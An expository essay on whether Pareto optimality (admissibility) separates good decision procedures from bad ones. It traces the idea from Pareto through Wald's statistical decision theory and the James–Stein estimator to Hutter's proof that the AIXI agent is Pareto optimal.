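# Whether Pareto optimality can distinguish good decision procedures from bad ones

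## What the Pareto test asks of a decision procedure

A decision procedure is the way an agent works out what to do. It is hard to tell good procedures from bad ones because a procedure that does well in some circumstances may do badly in others, and people disagree about which circumstances to expect. Pareto optimality is a test meant to avoid this problem. A procedure passes unless some rival would do at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. Statisticians took up the test in the 1940s, and passing it later became one of the results in favour of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

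The test assumes very little. That makes it hard to object to, and it also raises the worry that hardly anything fails.

### From people to environments

The idea comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wanted to prove that free competition serves a society best. As Mornati (2013) recounts in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, Pareto's first attempt, in 1894, converted different people's satisfactions into quantities of a single good and added them up. Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions have no common unit, and Pareto reworked the proof. By the *Manual* of 1906, the criterion had reached its lasting form, in which a society is at a maximum when any small move away from its position raises the satisfaction of some people and lowers that of others.

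In modern terms, a change is a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, and a situation is Pareto optimal when no such change remains. A Pareto optimal situation can still be quite unfair. If two people split a pie and leave a third with nothing, the split is Pareto optimal, because feeding the third person means taking from the other two. According to Mornati, Pareto concedes in the *Manual* that pure economics cannot determine whether free competition or collectivism is the better way to reach the maximum, which was more or less the question he had started with.

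The Pareto test can be applied to decision procedures by replacing people with possible environments. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018), an essay on the foundations of decision theory, makes this replacement explicitly and leaves the rest of the definition unchanged. There is also a similar reason not to add up results across environments. Pareto's critics saw no common scale for two people's satisfactions. Similarly, an agent that does not know which environment it is in, and has no agreed probabilities for the possibilities, has no agreed rate for trading a gain in one environment against a loss in another.

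The parallel is imperfect because all three people at the table exist, whereas only one of the environments is real. An agent that accepts a worse result in one environment to get a better result in another is gambling, and nobody is worse off unless the first environment turns out to be the real one.

### The definitions

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an agent and its surroundings as taking turns. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

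A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it could have seen. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. The *environment class* is the set of environments used to compare policies. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, usually with later rewards discounted. One policy *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every environment of the class and strictly higher in at least one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no available policy dominates it. "Undominated" and the statistical term "admissible" mean the same thing.

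A *prior* is a set of probability weights on the environments, fixed before the agent observes anything. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* for a prior if no other policy has a higher average value under those weights.

In symbols, write π for a policy, ν for an environment, M for the class and V(π, ν) for the value of π in ν. Then π dominates π′ when

V(π, ν) ≥ V(π′, ν) for every ν in M, and V(π, ν) > V(π′, ν) for at least one ν in M.

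A Bayes-optimal policy is a policy π that maximises the sum of w(ν) · V(π, ν) over all ν in M, where w(ν) is the weight of ν.

Leike and Hutter keep each reward r between 0 and 1 and give step t a discount factor γ(t), with the factors adding up to a finite number Γ. A policy's value is the expectation of γ(1)r(1) + γ(2)r(2) + …, divided by Γ. With factors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a policy that earns 1 at every step has value 1, and a policy that earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step has value 1/2. The earlier *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) adds up the rewards over a fixed lifespan instead. The definition of dominance is the same for both versions of value.

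A prior has *full support* if it gives every environment in the class a weight above zero. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls any such prior "positive" or "universal". Leike and Hutter use "universal" only when the class contains every computable environment.

### Four policies in two environments

A small table illustrates the test. Demski gives the first three pairs of payoffs and describes a fourth option that all the others dominate. A payoff of 1 in each environment fits that description.

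| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Dominated by | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 | none | 5.5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | none | 5.5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | A, B and C | 1 |

A beats D by 1 in both environments. B ties with D in environment 1 and beats it by 9 in environment 2, which is enough to dominate it. C ties with D in environment 2 and beats it by 9 in environment 1. D therefore fails the Pareto test, since A, B and C each dominate it.

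Of the six possible pairs, the test settles only the three that include D, so it leaves A, B and C unranked. A leads B by 1 in environment 1 but trails by 8 in environment 2. A trails C by 8 in environment 1 but leads by 1 in environment 2. B and C each lead the other by 9 in one environment. No gain, however large, can offset a loss in another environment. A policy worth 0.9 in environment 1 and 1,000 in environment 2 would not dominate B, because it scores 0.1 less than B in environment 1.

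Given a prior, Bayes-optimality does rank the four policies. With equal weights, B and C tie for first. With a weight of 0.9 on environment 1, C averages 9.1, A 2, B 1.9 and D 1. Policy A is undominated, but it is not best under any prior, because it beats B only when the weight on environment 1 is above 8/9 and beats C only when that weight is below 1/9.

Conversely, a dominated policy can be Bayes-optimal if the prior gives some environment zero weight. For example, B dominates a fifth policy worth 0 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. Under a prior that puts all its weight on environment 2, both policies have an expected value of 10, so both are Bayes-optimal. Any positive weight on environment 1 gives B the higher expected value, which is why full support matters.

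The columns of the table could also stand for two people served by a single agent, and part of the literature uses "Pareto optimality" in that sense. If the people share the same beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) prove that fixed weights no longer suffice when beliefs differ. Each person's weight must be multiplied, over time, by the probability that person's beliefs gave to what the agent has observed. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever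 turns out right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 in advance, against 20 from an even split. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favour. The mathematics is close to that of the environment version, except that the starting weights express whose interests count rather than how plausible an environment is.

### What the test can see

The definitions don't include how an agent arrives at its actions. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguish an "agent function" from an "agent program". The function maps what the agent has perceived to what it does, so it corresponds to a policy. The program runs on a machine and produces that function. They define a program's value as the value of the function it implements. Two programs that implement the same function therefore have the same value in every environment, so they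 must get the same result on the Pareto test.

Suppose one agent arrives at policy B by calculating expected payoffs, and another by consulting a horoscope that happens to recommend the same action after every history. Both earn 1 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2. Most people would call the horoscope a worse way of deciding, but the Pareto test can distinguish two procedures only when they would act differently, so it rates these two the same.

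Thinking time does count, but indirectly. Russell and Subramanian treat an agent that is still deliberating as taking a null action, so a slow program and a fast one implement different functions even if they would reach the same conclusion. In chess under tournament rules, a program that searches to the end of the game for the best move would lose on time.

The Pareto test depends on what counts as an environment. By definition, an environment's probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action, so it can respond to the agent's reasoning only through the agent's actions. Critch lists this as a limitation of the framework, saying that the clear divide between a machine's inner workings and its surroundings is highly inappropriate if somebody can copy or simulate the machine.

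### What the test leaves open

To call a policy undominated is to say something incomplete until one has fixed the environment class, the payoffs and the permitted rivals.

The choice of the class of environments affects the result most. Adding a third environment to the table, in which D earns 5 and the others earn nothing, makes D pass, although D behaves as before in the first two. Removing environment 2 instead makes C dominate all the other policies. Adding a suitable environment can make any dominated policy pass, but adding environments can make an undominated policy fail only if it tied with some rival in every old environment. A rough calculation suggests that failures quickly become rare as the class grows. If a fair coin decided which of two policies did better in each environment, one would dominate the other half the time in a class of two environments, and about once in 524,000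 trials in a class of twenty. Real policies' results are less independent across environments, but passing is still easy in a large and varied class.

The Pareto test compares values only within an environment, so multiplying every payoff in environment 2 by a thousand doesn't change the result. The result does depend on what is included in the payoff. Russell and Subramanian regard the utility function as external to the agent, part of the problem that its designer has to solve. If the designer ignores everything after a certain date, two policies that differ only after that date tie in every environment, so neither can dominate the other. Value is also the expected payoff, so a certain 10 and a one-in-ten chance of 100 count as equal.

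Whether a procedure is dominated also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Russell and Subramanian object to standards of rationality that compare an agent with every conceivable function, since no real machine can implement most of them in time. They propose looking for the best program that a given machine can run. They were concerned with expected value, but the same restriction makes sense for dominance. If no available machine can carry out A, B or C, then D is undominated.

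Definitions also differ on whether an agent may randomise. Leike and Hutter define a policy as specifying one action after each history, whereas Critch lets the agent choose among policies at random at the start. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between B and C would expect 5.5 in either environment, so A would be dominated.

### Necessary and sufficient

Hutter called Pareto optimality "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", and repeated the remark in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). This means that a good procedure must pass the test, but it leaves open whether a bad one could pass too.

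The case for necessity is strong. If a rival dominates the agent's present policy, the agent loses nothing by switching, whichever environment is real, and may gain. This argument requires no probabilities, but it does assume, as Hutter does explicitly, that the real environment belongs to the class. An agent that gave up D because of the two-environment table would lose 5 points if it were actually in the third environment. The agent must also be able to find the better policy and adopt it without using up the gain. Where these conditions hold, it is hard to see what could justify keeping a dominated policy.

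Sufficiency is much harder to defend. B passes although it earns 1 in environment 1, where 10 was available. Similarly, Critch points out that a policy that serves one person and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, though two nations bargaining over a shared machine would be unlikely to accept it. Such cases arise because a policy that does strictly better than every rival in even one environment cannot be dominated, however badly it does in the others. C would still pass if its payoff in environment 2 were minus a million.

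The test's usefulness as a filter therefore depends on how many policies lack such an environment. In a table with two columns, one policy in four fails, but Hutter's agent is tested on a class that contains every environment a computer could generate.

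## Statisticians on undominated rules, from the 1940s

Statisticians had worked with the Pareto test for about half a century before Hutter applied it to AIXI. Much of the theory comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats testing a hypothesis, estimating a quantity and planning an experiment as versions of one problem, choosing a policy under uncertainty.

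### Wald's setting

In one of Wald's examples, a buyer has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing what share of them is defective. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the buyer draws a sample. The unknown share is the *state*. A *decision rule* specifies, for every sample the buyer might draw, whether to keep inspecting, accept the batch or reject it. The *loss* is a number for each combination of state and decision. It is larger the worse the batch is when the buyer accepts a bad one, and the better the batch is when the buyer rejects a good one. A rule's *risk* in a given state is its expected loss plus the expected cost of inspection.

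The setup is the same as in the previous section, but the vocabulary differs. Statisticians call an environment a "state" and a policy a "decision rule". They use risk, which is value with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Wald called undominated rules "admissible", and a rule that dominates another "uniformly better".

In another of Wald's examples, an experimenter takes nine measurements, scattered around an unknown true value θ with variance 1, and must decide whether θ is below zero. One rule uses the average of the measurements and another uses their median. The loss from a wrong answer is 1, or 0 if θ is so close to zero that the answer hardly matters. At θ = 0.5, the average gives the wrong answer about 6.7% of the time and the median about 11%. The average also does better at every other θ for which errors count, so it dominates the median. The experimenter can therefore discard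 the median rule without any opinion about θ.

In most pairs of rules, neither dominates the other, and Wald describes dominance as only a partial ordering. The statistician Erich Lehmann introduced the *complete class* as a way to apply dominance to many rules at once. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. A statistician who has found a complete class can ignore the rules outside it.

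Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that under weak conditions, if a rule isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior, some Bayes-optimal rule has a risk at least as low in every state. Such theorems are called complete class theorems. The result is surprising because the definition of dominance doesn't mention priors. Wald wrote in the 1950 book that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He studied Bayes-optimal rules mainly for their role in the mathematics.

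### Proving the theorem for finitely many environments

Each direction has a short proof when there are finitely many environments, all values are finite, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Values are easier to use here than risks, so higher is better again.

The first direction starts from a prior. Let π be Bayes-optimal for a full-support prior w, and suppose that some policy π′ dominates π. Then V(π′, ν) − V(π, ν) is at least zero in every environment ν and above zero in at least one. Multiplying each difference by the positive weight w(ν) and adding up gives

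Σ w(ν) · V(π′, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

So π′ has a higher average value than π, which contradicts the assumption that π is Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal policy for a full-support prior is therefore undominated.

Wald also points out that if all the Bayes-optimal policies for a prior have the same values in every environment, they are undominated even when the prior lacks full support. A policy that dominated one of them would have at least as high an average value under the prior, so it would be Bayes-optimal too. But its values would differ from theirs in some environment, which contradicts the assumption.

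The second direction starts from an undominated policy π and constructs a prior for which it is Bayes-optimal.

1. With k environments, plot each policy as a point with k coordinates, which are its values in the k environments. Let S be the set of all these points and p the point for π. If two policies give the points s and t, choosing the first with probability λ and the second otherwise gives λs + (1 − λ)t. S therefore contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.
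2. Let Q be the set of points that exceed p in every coordinate. Q is convex too, and it shares no point with S, since a policy at such a point would dominate π.
3. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface separates any two convex sets that have no point in common. In two dimensions the surface is a line. In algebra, there are weights w(1), …, w(k), not all zero, and a number c, such that the weighted sum w(1)s(1) + … + w(k)s(k) is at most c for every s in S, and the same sum is at least c for every point in Q.
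4. None of the weights is negative. If w(1) were, one could take a point in Q and raise its first coordinate without limit. The point would stay in Q, but its weighted sum would fall below c.
5. Since p is in S, its weighted sum is at most c. Since points of Q lie as close to p as one likes, its weighted sum is also at least c. It therefore equals c, and no policy has a higher one. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a prior, and π is Bayes-optimal for it.

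Step 2 uses only part of the assumption that π is undominated. It uses the fact that no policy beats π in *every* environment, but the assumption also rules out policies that tie with π in some environments and beat it in the rest. Because the proof doesn't use this second part, it cannot exclude weights of zero.

### Randomising between the four policies

In the previous section's table, policy A was undominated although no prior made it best. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because A is dominated once the agent may randomise. An even mixture of B (worth 1 and 10) and C (worth 10 and 1) is worth 5.5 in both environments, while A is worth 2 in each.

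Many uneven mixtures dominate A too. An agent that chooses B with probability t and C otherwise expects 10 − 9t in environment 1 and 1 + 9t in environment 2. Both values exceed 2 for any t between 1/9 and 8/9.

The undominated policies are now B, C and the mixtures of the two, which lie on the line where the two values add up to 11. All of them are Bayes-optimal for equal weights, and a proper mixture is optimal for no other prior. B is optimal for any prior that gives environment 1 a weight of at most 1/2. If A were worth 6 instead of 2 in both environments, it would lie above the line, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be the best policy for any weight on environment 1 between 4/9 and 5/9.

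The theorem depends on this use of mixtures, which is open to question. An agent that tosses a coin between B and C receives either 1 or 10, never the average of 5.5. The mixture is better than a certain 2 only if expected value is the right measure of a gamble. Wald's framework includes randomised rules and defines risk as an expectation, so the question doesn't arise there.

### The zero forecast

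Step 2 does leave a gap. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability q that a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is then (1 − q)² in the state "heads" and q² in the state "tails".

Always forecasting q = 0 is undominated, because its loss is zero if the coin lands tails, while every other forecast then has a positive loss. However, a forecaster who gives heads a prior probability h has an expected loss of h(1 − q)² + (1 − h)q², which is lowest at q = h. Forecasting zero is therefore optimal only when h = 0, meaning the prior rules out heads.

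This is because raising the forecast from 0 to 0.01 increases the loss by 0.0001 if the coin lands tails and reduces it by 0.0199 if it lands heads, a ratio of 1 to 199. The ratio improves without limit as the step gets smaller, so anyone who gives heads any weight at all will prefer some forecast above 0 to a forecast of 0.

This can happen only because there are infinitely many forecasts to choose from. If the forecaster had to use multiples of 0.1, moving from zero to 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.01 if the coin landed tails and lower it by 0.19 if it landed heads, so zero would be the best forecast for anyone who gave heads a weight of up to 5%. With multiples of 0.001, the limit would be 0.05%. For any finite list of rules and finitely many states, every undominated rule is optimal for some full-support prior, again assuming that the agent may randomise. *Complete Class* says that the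 prior given by the separating line has full support, which is true for its four policies but not in general.

### The same equivalence in game theory

Wald also interpreted the decision problem as a game in which Nature picks the state and the experimenter picks the rule. In this game, a prior is a randomised strategy for Nature. Game theorists later proved versions of the theorem in which a player is uncertain about the other players' choices instead of the state of the world.

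The economist David Pearce published two such results in 1984, for games with finitely many strategies. First, a strategy is a best response to some belief about the other players exactly when no mixture of strategies beats it against everything those players might do. Second, it is a best response to some *full-support* belief exactly when no mixture dominates it in the sense used here, where ties are allowed. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, derive both results from a general theorem that also covers statistical rules. They remark that statisticians seem not to have noticed that the belief can have full support.

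Their proof works in the opposite direction from the one above. It starts with a strategy x that is not a best response to any full-support belief. Each such belief gives a list of how much the player would gain by switching from x to each other strategy. Every list contains at least one positive number, since otherwise x would be a best response. The lists form a convex set that never meets the region where all gains are zero or negative, so a hyperplane separates the two. Its weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities of a mixture that does at least as well as x under every full-support belief and better under at least one, so the mixture dominates x. The hyperplane in Wald's theorem gives a prior instead of a dominating mixture. This version of the proof needs a finite list of strategies because the hyperplane lies in a space with one dimension for each strategy other than x.

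One of their examples is structured like the four-policy table. A player can choose T, which gives 0 or 1 depending on the opponent's move, B, which gives 1 when T would give 0 and 0 when T would give 1, or M, which gives 0.4 either way. M is never a best response, and the construction yields an even mixture of T and B, which gives an expected 0.5 either way. If M gives 0.7 instead, nothing dominates it, and it is the best choice for a player who thinks the opponent's two moves are about equally likely.

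Cheng and Börgers study what an outside observer can predict about a rational player when the observer knows the payoffs but not the player's beliefs. The observer can predict that the player will avoid dominated strategies, and the equivalence implies that any sharper prediction could be wrong. For the same reason, passing the Pareto test guarantees only that a policy is optimal under some belief, which may be absurd.

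### Infinitely many states

Most statistical problems have infinitely many states. An unknown proportion, for example, can be any number between 0 and 1. The two directions of the theorem behave differently in these problems.

For an infinite list of states, the first direction still holds as long as the values are bounded. The weights can be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. For a continuous range of states, no prior can give every state a positive weight, so a rival might do better only at a state with zero weight. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, therefore add two conditions. Risk must vary continuously with the state, so that an improvement at one state extends to nearby states, and the prior must give some weight to every neighbourhood.

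The second direction, that every undominated rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, needs more qualification. Suppose the only evidence about an unknown quantity θ, which could be any real number, is a single measurement x with variance 1. The obvious estimate is x itself. Its risk under squared error is 1 whatever θ is, and no other estimate dominates it. But it isn't Bayes-optimal for any prior. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance v, the best estimate is x multiplied by v/(1 + v), and its average risk is v/(1 + v). With v = 99, that is 0.99, compared with 1 for x. The difference approaches zero as the prior widens, but never reaches it.

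Wald dealt with such cases by widening the class to include every "Bayes solution in the wide sense." A rule is one if, for some sequence of priors, the gap between its average risk and the lowest possible average risk shrinks to zero. Under general conditions these rules form a complete class, at least for comparisons with rules whose risk is bounded. Under further restrictions, the ordinary Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class by themselves.

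### A bad rule that passes

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate p, the probability of heads, and the loss is again the squared error. One estimator is always 0.5, regardless of the tosses. The other is the sample mean, the share of heads observed.

The constant estimate has a risk of (p − 0.5)², and the sample mean has a risk of p(1 − p)/10. For a fair coin, the constant has a risk of 0 and the sample mean 0.025. For a coin with a bias of 0.9, the constant has a risk of 0.16 and the sample mean 0.009. The constant is better for biases between about 0.35 and 0.65, and worse elsewhere.

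No estimator dominates one that always puts a coin's probability of heads at 0.5. An estimator that did would need zero risk when the coin is fair, so it would have to give 0.5 after every sequence of tosses that a fair coin can produce. A fair coin can produce any sequence, so it would be the same estimator. The same argument works for any constant strictly between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of 0.93 for every coin. Even after a million tosses, when the sample mean is almost exactly right, the constant estimate is still undominated.

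The sample mean is also undominated. Dividing the loss at each bias p strictly between 0 and 1 by p(1 − p) doesn't change which estimators do better at any given bias. With this rescaled loss, the sample mean is the only optimal estimator for a prior that treats all biases as equally likely, so nothing dominates it. Under the original loss, however, it is Bayes-optimal only for priors under which the coin always lands the same way. After ten tails in a row, the sample mean is exactly 0, while anyone who gave any weight to biases between 0 and 1 would give a higher estimate. An estimator can therefore be sensible even if only unreasonable priors make it optimal.

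### Good rules that fail

Berestycki and Sejdinovic's lecture notes on statistics (2019) give a simple example of a respectable rule that is dominated. A number x is drawn from between 0 and an unknown limit θ, with every value equally likely. Since x is on average half of θ, the natural estimate of θ is 2x, which is right on average. Under squared error, its risk is θ²/3. The estimate 1.5x is too low on average, but its risk is θ²/4, so it dominates 2x. They add that 1.5x beats every other multiple of x, but an estimate of a different form might still dominate it.

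Changing the loss can also make a rule fail. Polson and Zantedeschi consider a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a coin from the share of heads so far, and they use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. After ten tails the forecast for heads is zero, so the loss is infinite if heads comes up next. Ten tosses of a fair coin come out all alike only once in 512 trials, but even a small chance of an infinite loss makes the risk infinite, and the same holds for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count raises the forecast after ten tails to 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. The risk is then finite for every such bias, and the adjusted rule dominates the original, which was undominated under squared error.

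The most famous failure is that of the sample mean, which the statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 can be dominated even under squared error. In one example, there are ten unknown quantities θ₁, …, θ₁₀, each with one independent estimate xᵢ that is normally distributed around the true value with variance 1. Each xᵢ could be a sample mean. The loss is the total of the ten squared errors, so using each xᵢ as the estimate of θᵢ has a risk of 10, whatever the true values are. When only one of the quantities is being estimated, no other method dominates this one.

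In 1961, Willard James and Stein published an explicit estimator that dominates it when all ten count together. Write ‖x‖² for the sum of the ten squares xᵢ². The James–Stein estimator multiplies every xᵢ by the same factor, 1 − 8/‖x‖², which usually pulls all the estimates some way towards zero. Expanding the squared error gives a risk of

10 − 16 · E[Σ (xᵢ − θᵢ)xᵢ / ‖x‖²] + 64 · E[1/‖x‖²],

where E stands for the expectation. An integration by parts, now called Stein's identity, shows that the first expectation equals 8 · E[1/‖x‖²]. The risk is therefore

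10 − 64 · E[1/‖x‖²],

which is below 10 for every set of true values. If all ten quantities are zero, E[1/‖x‖²] is 1/8 and the risk is 2. If they all equal 1, the risk is at most 6.5. If they all equal 10, it is just over 9.9, so the gain is tiny but still there.

The ten quantities can be unrelated, such as the weight of a fish and the height of a bridge, as long as each is in units that make the variance 1. The improvement applies only to the total, and the estimate of any one quantity may get worse. Pulling the estimates towards any fixed point, not just zero, also dominates the original method, with the largest gain when the true values are near that point. The result holds for three or more quantities, but not for one or two.

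The James–Stein estimator fails the test too. When ‖x‖² is below 8, the factor is negative and reverses the sign of every estimate. Replacing negative factors with zero gives a rule that dominates the original.

Stein's result also shows that Wald's wider class, though complete, can contain dominated rules. With ten quantities, the original method is still a Bayes solution in the wide sense, because its average risk exceeds the best possible by 10/(1 + v), which goes to zero as the prior variance v grows. The rule that ignores all data and estimates every quantity as zero is undominated, for the same reason as the constant estimate of the coin. Yet if all ten true values are 10, this rule has a risk of 1,000, compared with 10 for the original method, which is dominated.

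### More than one kind of admissibility

Statisticians also use "admissible" for standards that have little to do with risk. Polson and Zantedeschi compare four criteria, each for a different part of a forecasting system. The first is Wald's, applied to the forecasts. The second requires a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis to remain valid whenever the user stops. The third concerns ranges meant to contain the next outcome with a stated frequency. The fourth requires the average risk of a repeated strategy to approach the best achievable level in every state. For each pair of criteria, they construct a system that meets one and fails the other, and a second system that does the reverse.

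This theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because each criterion applies to a different component. A system can therefore combine an excellent forecaster with a useless test of evidence. Polson and Zantedeschi acknowledge that the separation may look like a matter of definition, but reply that all their examples use the same coin-tossing experiment, with both relevant components active in each.

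Their coin forecaster is the more informative case because two standards apply to the same forecasts. If the share of heads so far is taken as the true probability of heads, the forecast after the next toss will on average equal the present one, so by that standard the forecaster has nothing to correct. Yet under log loss, a simple adjustment does better for every bias strictly between 0 and 1.

### What statisticians concluded

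Wald used admissibility to narrow the choice of rules and other principles to choose among those that remained. With a known prior, one can pick the rule with the lowest average risk. Without one, Wald thought it generally reasonable to pick a *minimax* rule, whose highest risk across all states is as low as possible. Wald conceded that Nature hardly wants to maximise the experimenter's risk, but considered it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

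These principles rank the four estimators below for the ten coin tosses, which the Pareto test cannot rank because all four are undominated. Here x is the number of heads.

| Estimate of the bias | Highest risk at any bias | Average risk if all biases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, whatever x is | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| x/10 (sample mean) | 0.025 | 0.0167 |
| (x + 1)/12 | 0.0174 | 0.0139 |
| (x + 1.58)/13.16 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

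The third estimator is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior in the last column, and the fourth is the minimax rule. The best estimator differs between the two criteria, but the constant estimate is last by a wide margin under both.

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a more radical lesson in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He argues that analyzing admissibility leads from the orthodox statistics of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to personal probabilities, and admits that this is controversial. Whether the theorem gives an agent a reason to act on a prior is still disputed.

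Textbook authors have been less enthusiastic about admissibility as a standard. Berestycki and Sejdinovic call it "a weak requirement", because it means the absence of a fault rather than the presence of a merit. James Berger's *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (1985) generally advises against using inadmissible rules, but allows that a statistician may reasonably keep a simple one if the rule that dominates it is complicated and only slightly better.

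## Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, 2000 to 2007

In most of the statisticians' problems, the only unknown was a number, such as the bias of a coin. AIXI has to act knowing only that a computer program could describe its surroundings. Hutter introduced it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but admitted that it was difficult to prove this rigorously, or to say in which sense AIXI was optimal. The Pareto theorem, which followed two years later, gave one sense in which it was.

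### How AIXI chooses its actions

In each cycle AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward, together called a *percept*. If AIXI knew its environment, it could find the best policy by working backwards, a method associated with the mathematician Richard Bellman. For every history that could precede the last action, it would pick the action with the highest expected reward. It would then pick the second-to-last action, assuming it would make those final choices, and so on back to the start. Hutter kept this calculation but replaced the unknown environment with a weighted average of all the candidate environments.

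The candidates include every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. A random environment can qualify, because a very short program can assign a probability of 1/2 to each side of a coin even though no program can predict the tosses. Hutter considered admitting every environment, but thought that this would lead "at best to negative results". The candidates also include environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and Leike and Hutter suggest interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies.

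An environment ν has weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed general-purpose computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. No program on this computer is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1. Any full-support prior over this class is a *universal prior*, and the one with these weights is the standard choice.

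Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the weights to two maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, so every weight is above zero. William of Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so simpler environments get more weight. Shane Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates the second maxim with an IQ test question that asks which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the evidence equally well, but the correct answer on the test is the simpler one.

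The weighted average is called the *mixture*, written ξ. If ν(h) is the probability that ν produces the percepts in a history h, given the actions in h, then

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h),

where the sum runs over all environments in the class.

A game from *Universal Intelligence* shows how the mixture learns. In each cycle, the agent earns 1 if it correctly guesses how many of two tossed coins land heads. Suppose there are only two candidates, one with fair coins and one in which each coin lands heads 90% of the time. If the program for the biased coins is two bits longer, the fair coins get four times as much weight, or 0.8 to 0.2 after scaling. The mixture then gives exactly one head a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.436, and two heads a probability of 0.362, so the agent guesses one. If two heads come up, Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. Two heads now has a probability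 of about 0.50 and one head about 0.36, so the agent switches to guessing two.

The guesses in this game don't affect what the agent sees, but in other environments an action may be worth taking because of what it reveals. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because its calculation lets its later choices depend on what it has observed by then.

AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Leike and Hutter note that such a policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount factors have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. If several actions tie, AIXI may take any of them. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no real machine could run AIXI, and it serves instead as a mathematical standard.

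### Why Hutter needed a weaker standard

AIXI's approach to unknown environments comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which has much stronger guarantees than AIXI does. Suppose a sequence of zeros and ones has a shortest program of 100 bits, and Solomonoff's predictor sees the digits one at a time. At each step, take the gap between 1 and the probability it gave the correct digit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the squares of these gaps add up to less than 35 over the whole infinite sequence, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect.

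Nothing comparable holds for an agent whose actions have consequences. The same survey describes two environments in which the first action determines every reward. In one, action 1 brings a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 0 brings nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it gets nothing in one of the two environments and has no chance to learn from the mistake. Every policy is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so every policy is Pareto optimal on this small class.

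In a second example, the agent can recover, but only slowly. One answer out of 1,024 earns a reward, and the agent learns only whether each guess is right. Ten bits can specify the answer, yet for any fixed order of guessing there is an environment in which the first 1,023 guesses are wrong. The number of errors can therefore grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment.

Hutter concluded that one has to expect less of a universal agent than of a universal predictor. No agent can come close to the best possible result in every environment, but one can still ask whether another policy would improve on it everywhere.

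### The theorem and its proof

Hutter's 2002 theorem states that no policy dominates AIXI. Write π* for AIXI's policy. The first step is to show that, for any policy π, the value in the mixture is the weighted sum of the values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

To see why, let R(h) be the total reward in a complete history h. The value of π in ξ is the sum of R(h) · ξ(h) over all the histories that π could produce. Replacing ξ(h) with Σ w(ν) · ν(h) and adding up one environment at a time gives the right-hand side. Hutter calls this property linearity. Because of it, a policy does best in the blended environment ξ exactly when it has the best weighted average across the separate environments.

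The rest of the proof repeats the earlier argument that a Bayes-optimal rule for a full-support prior is undominated. Because every weight is positive, a policy that dominated π* would have a higher value in ξ than π* does, which is impossible because π* maximizes value in ξ.

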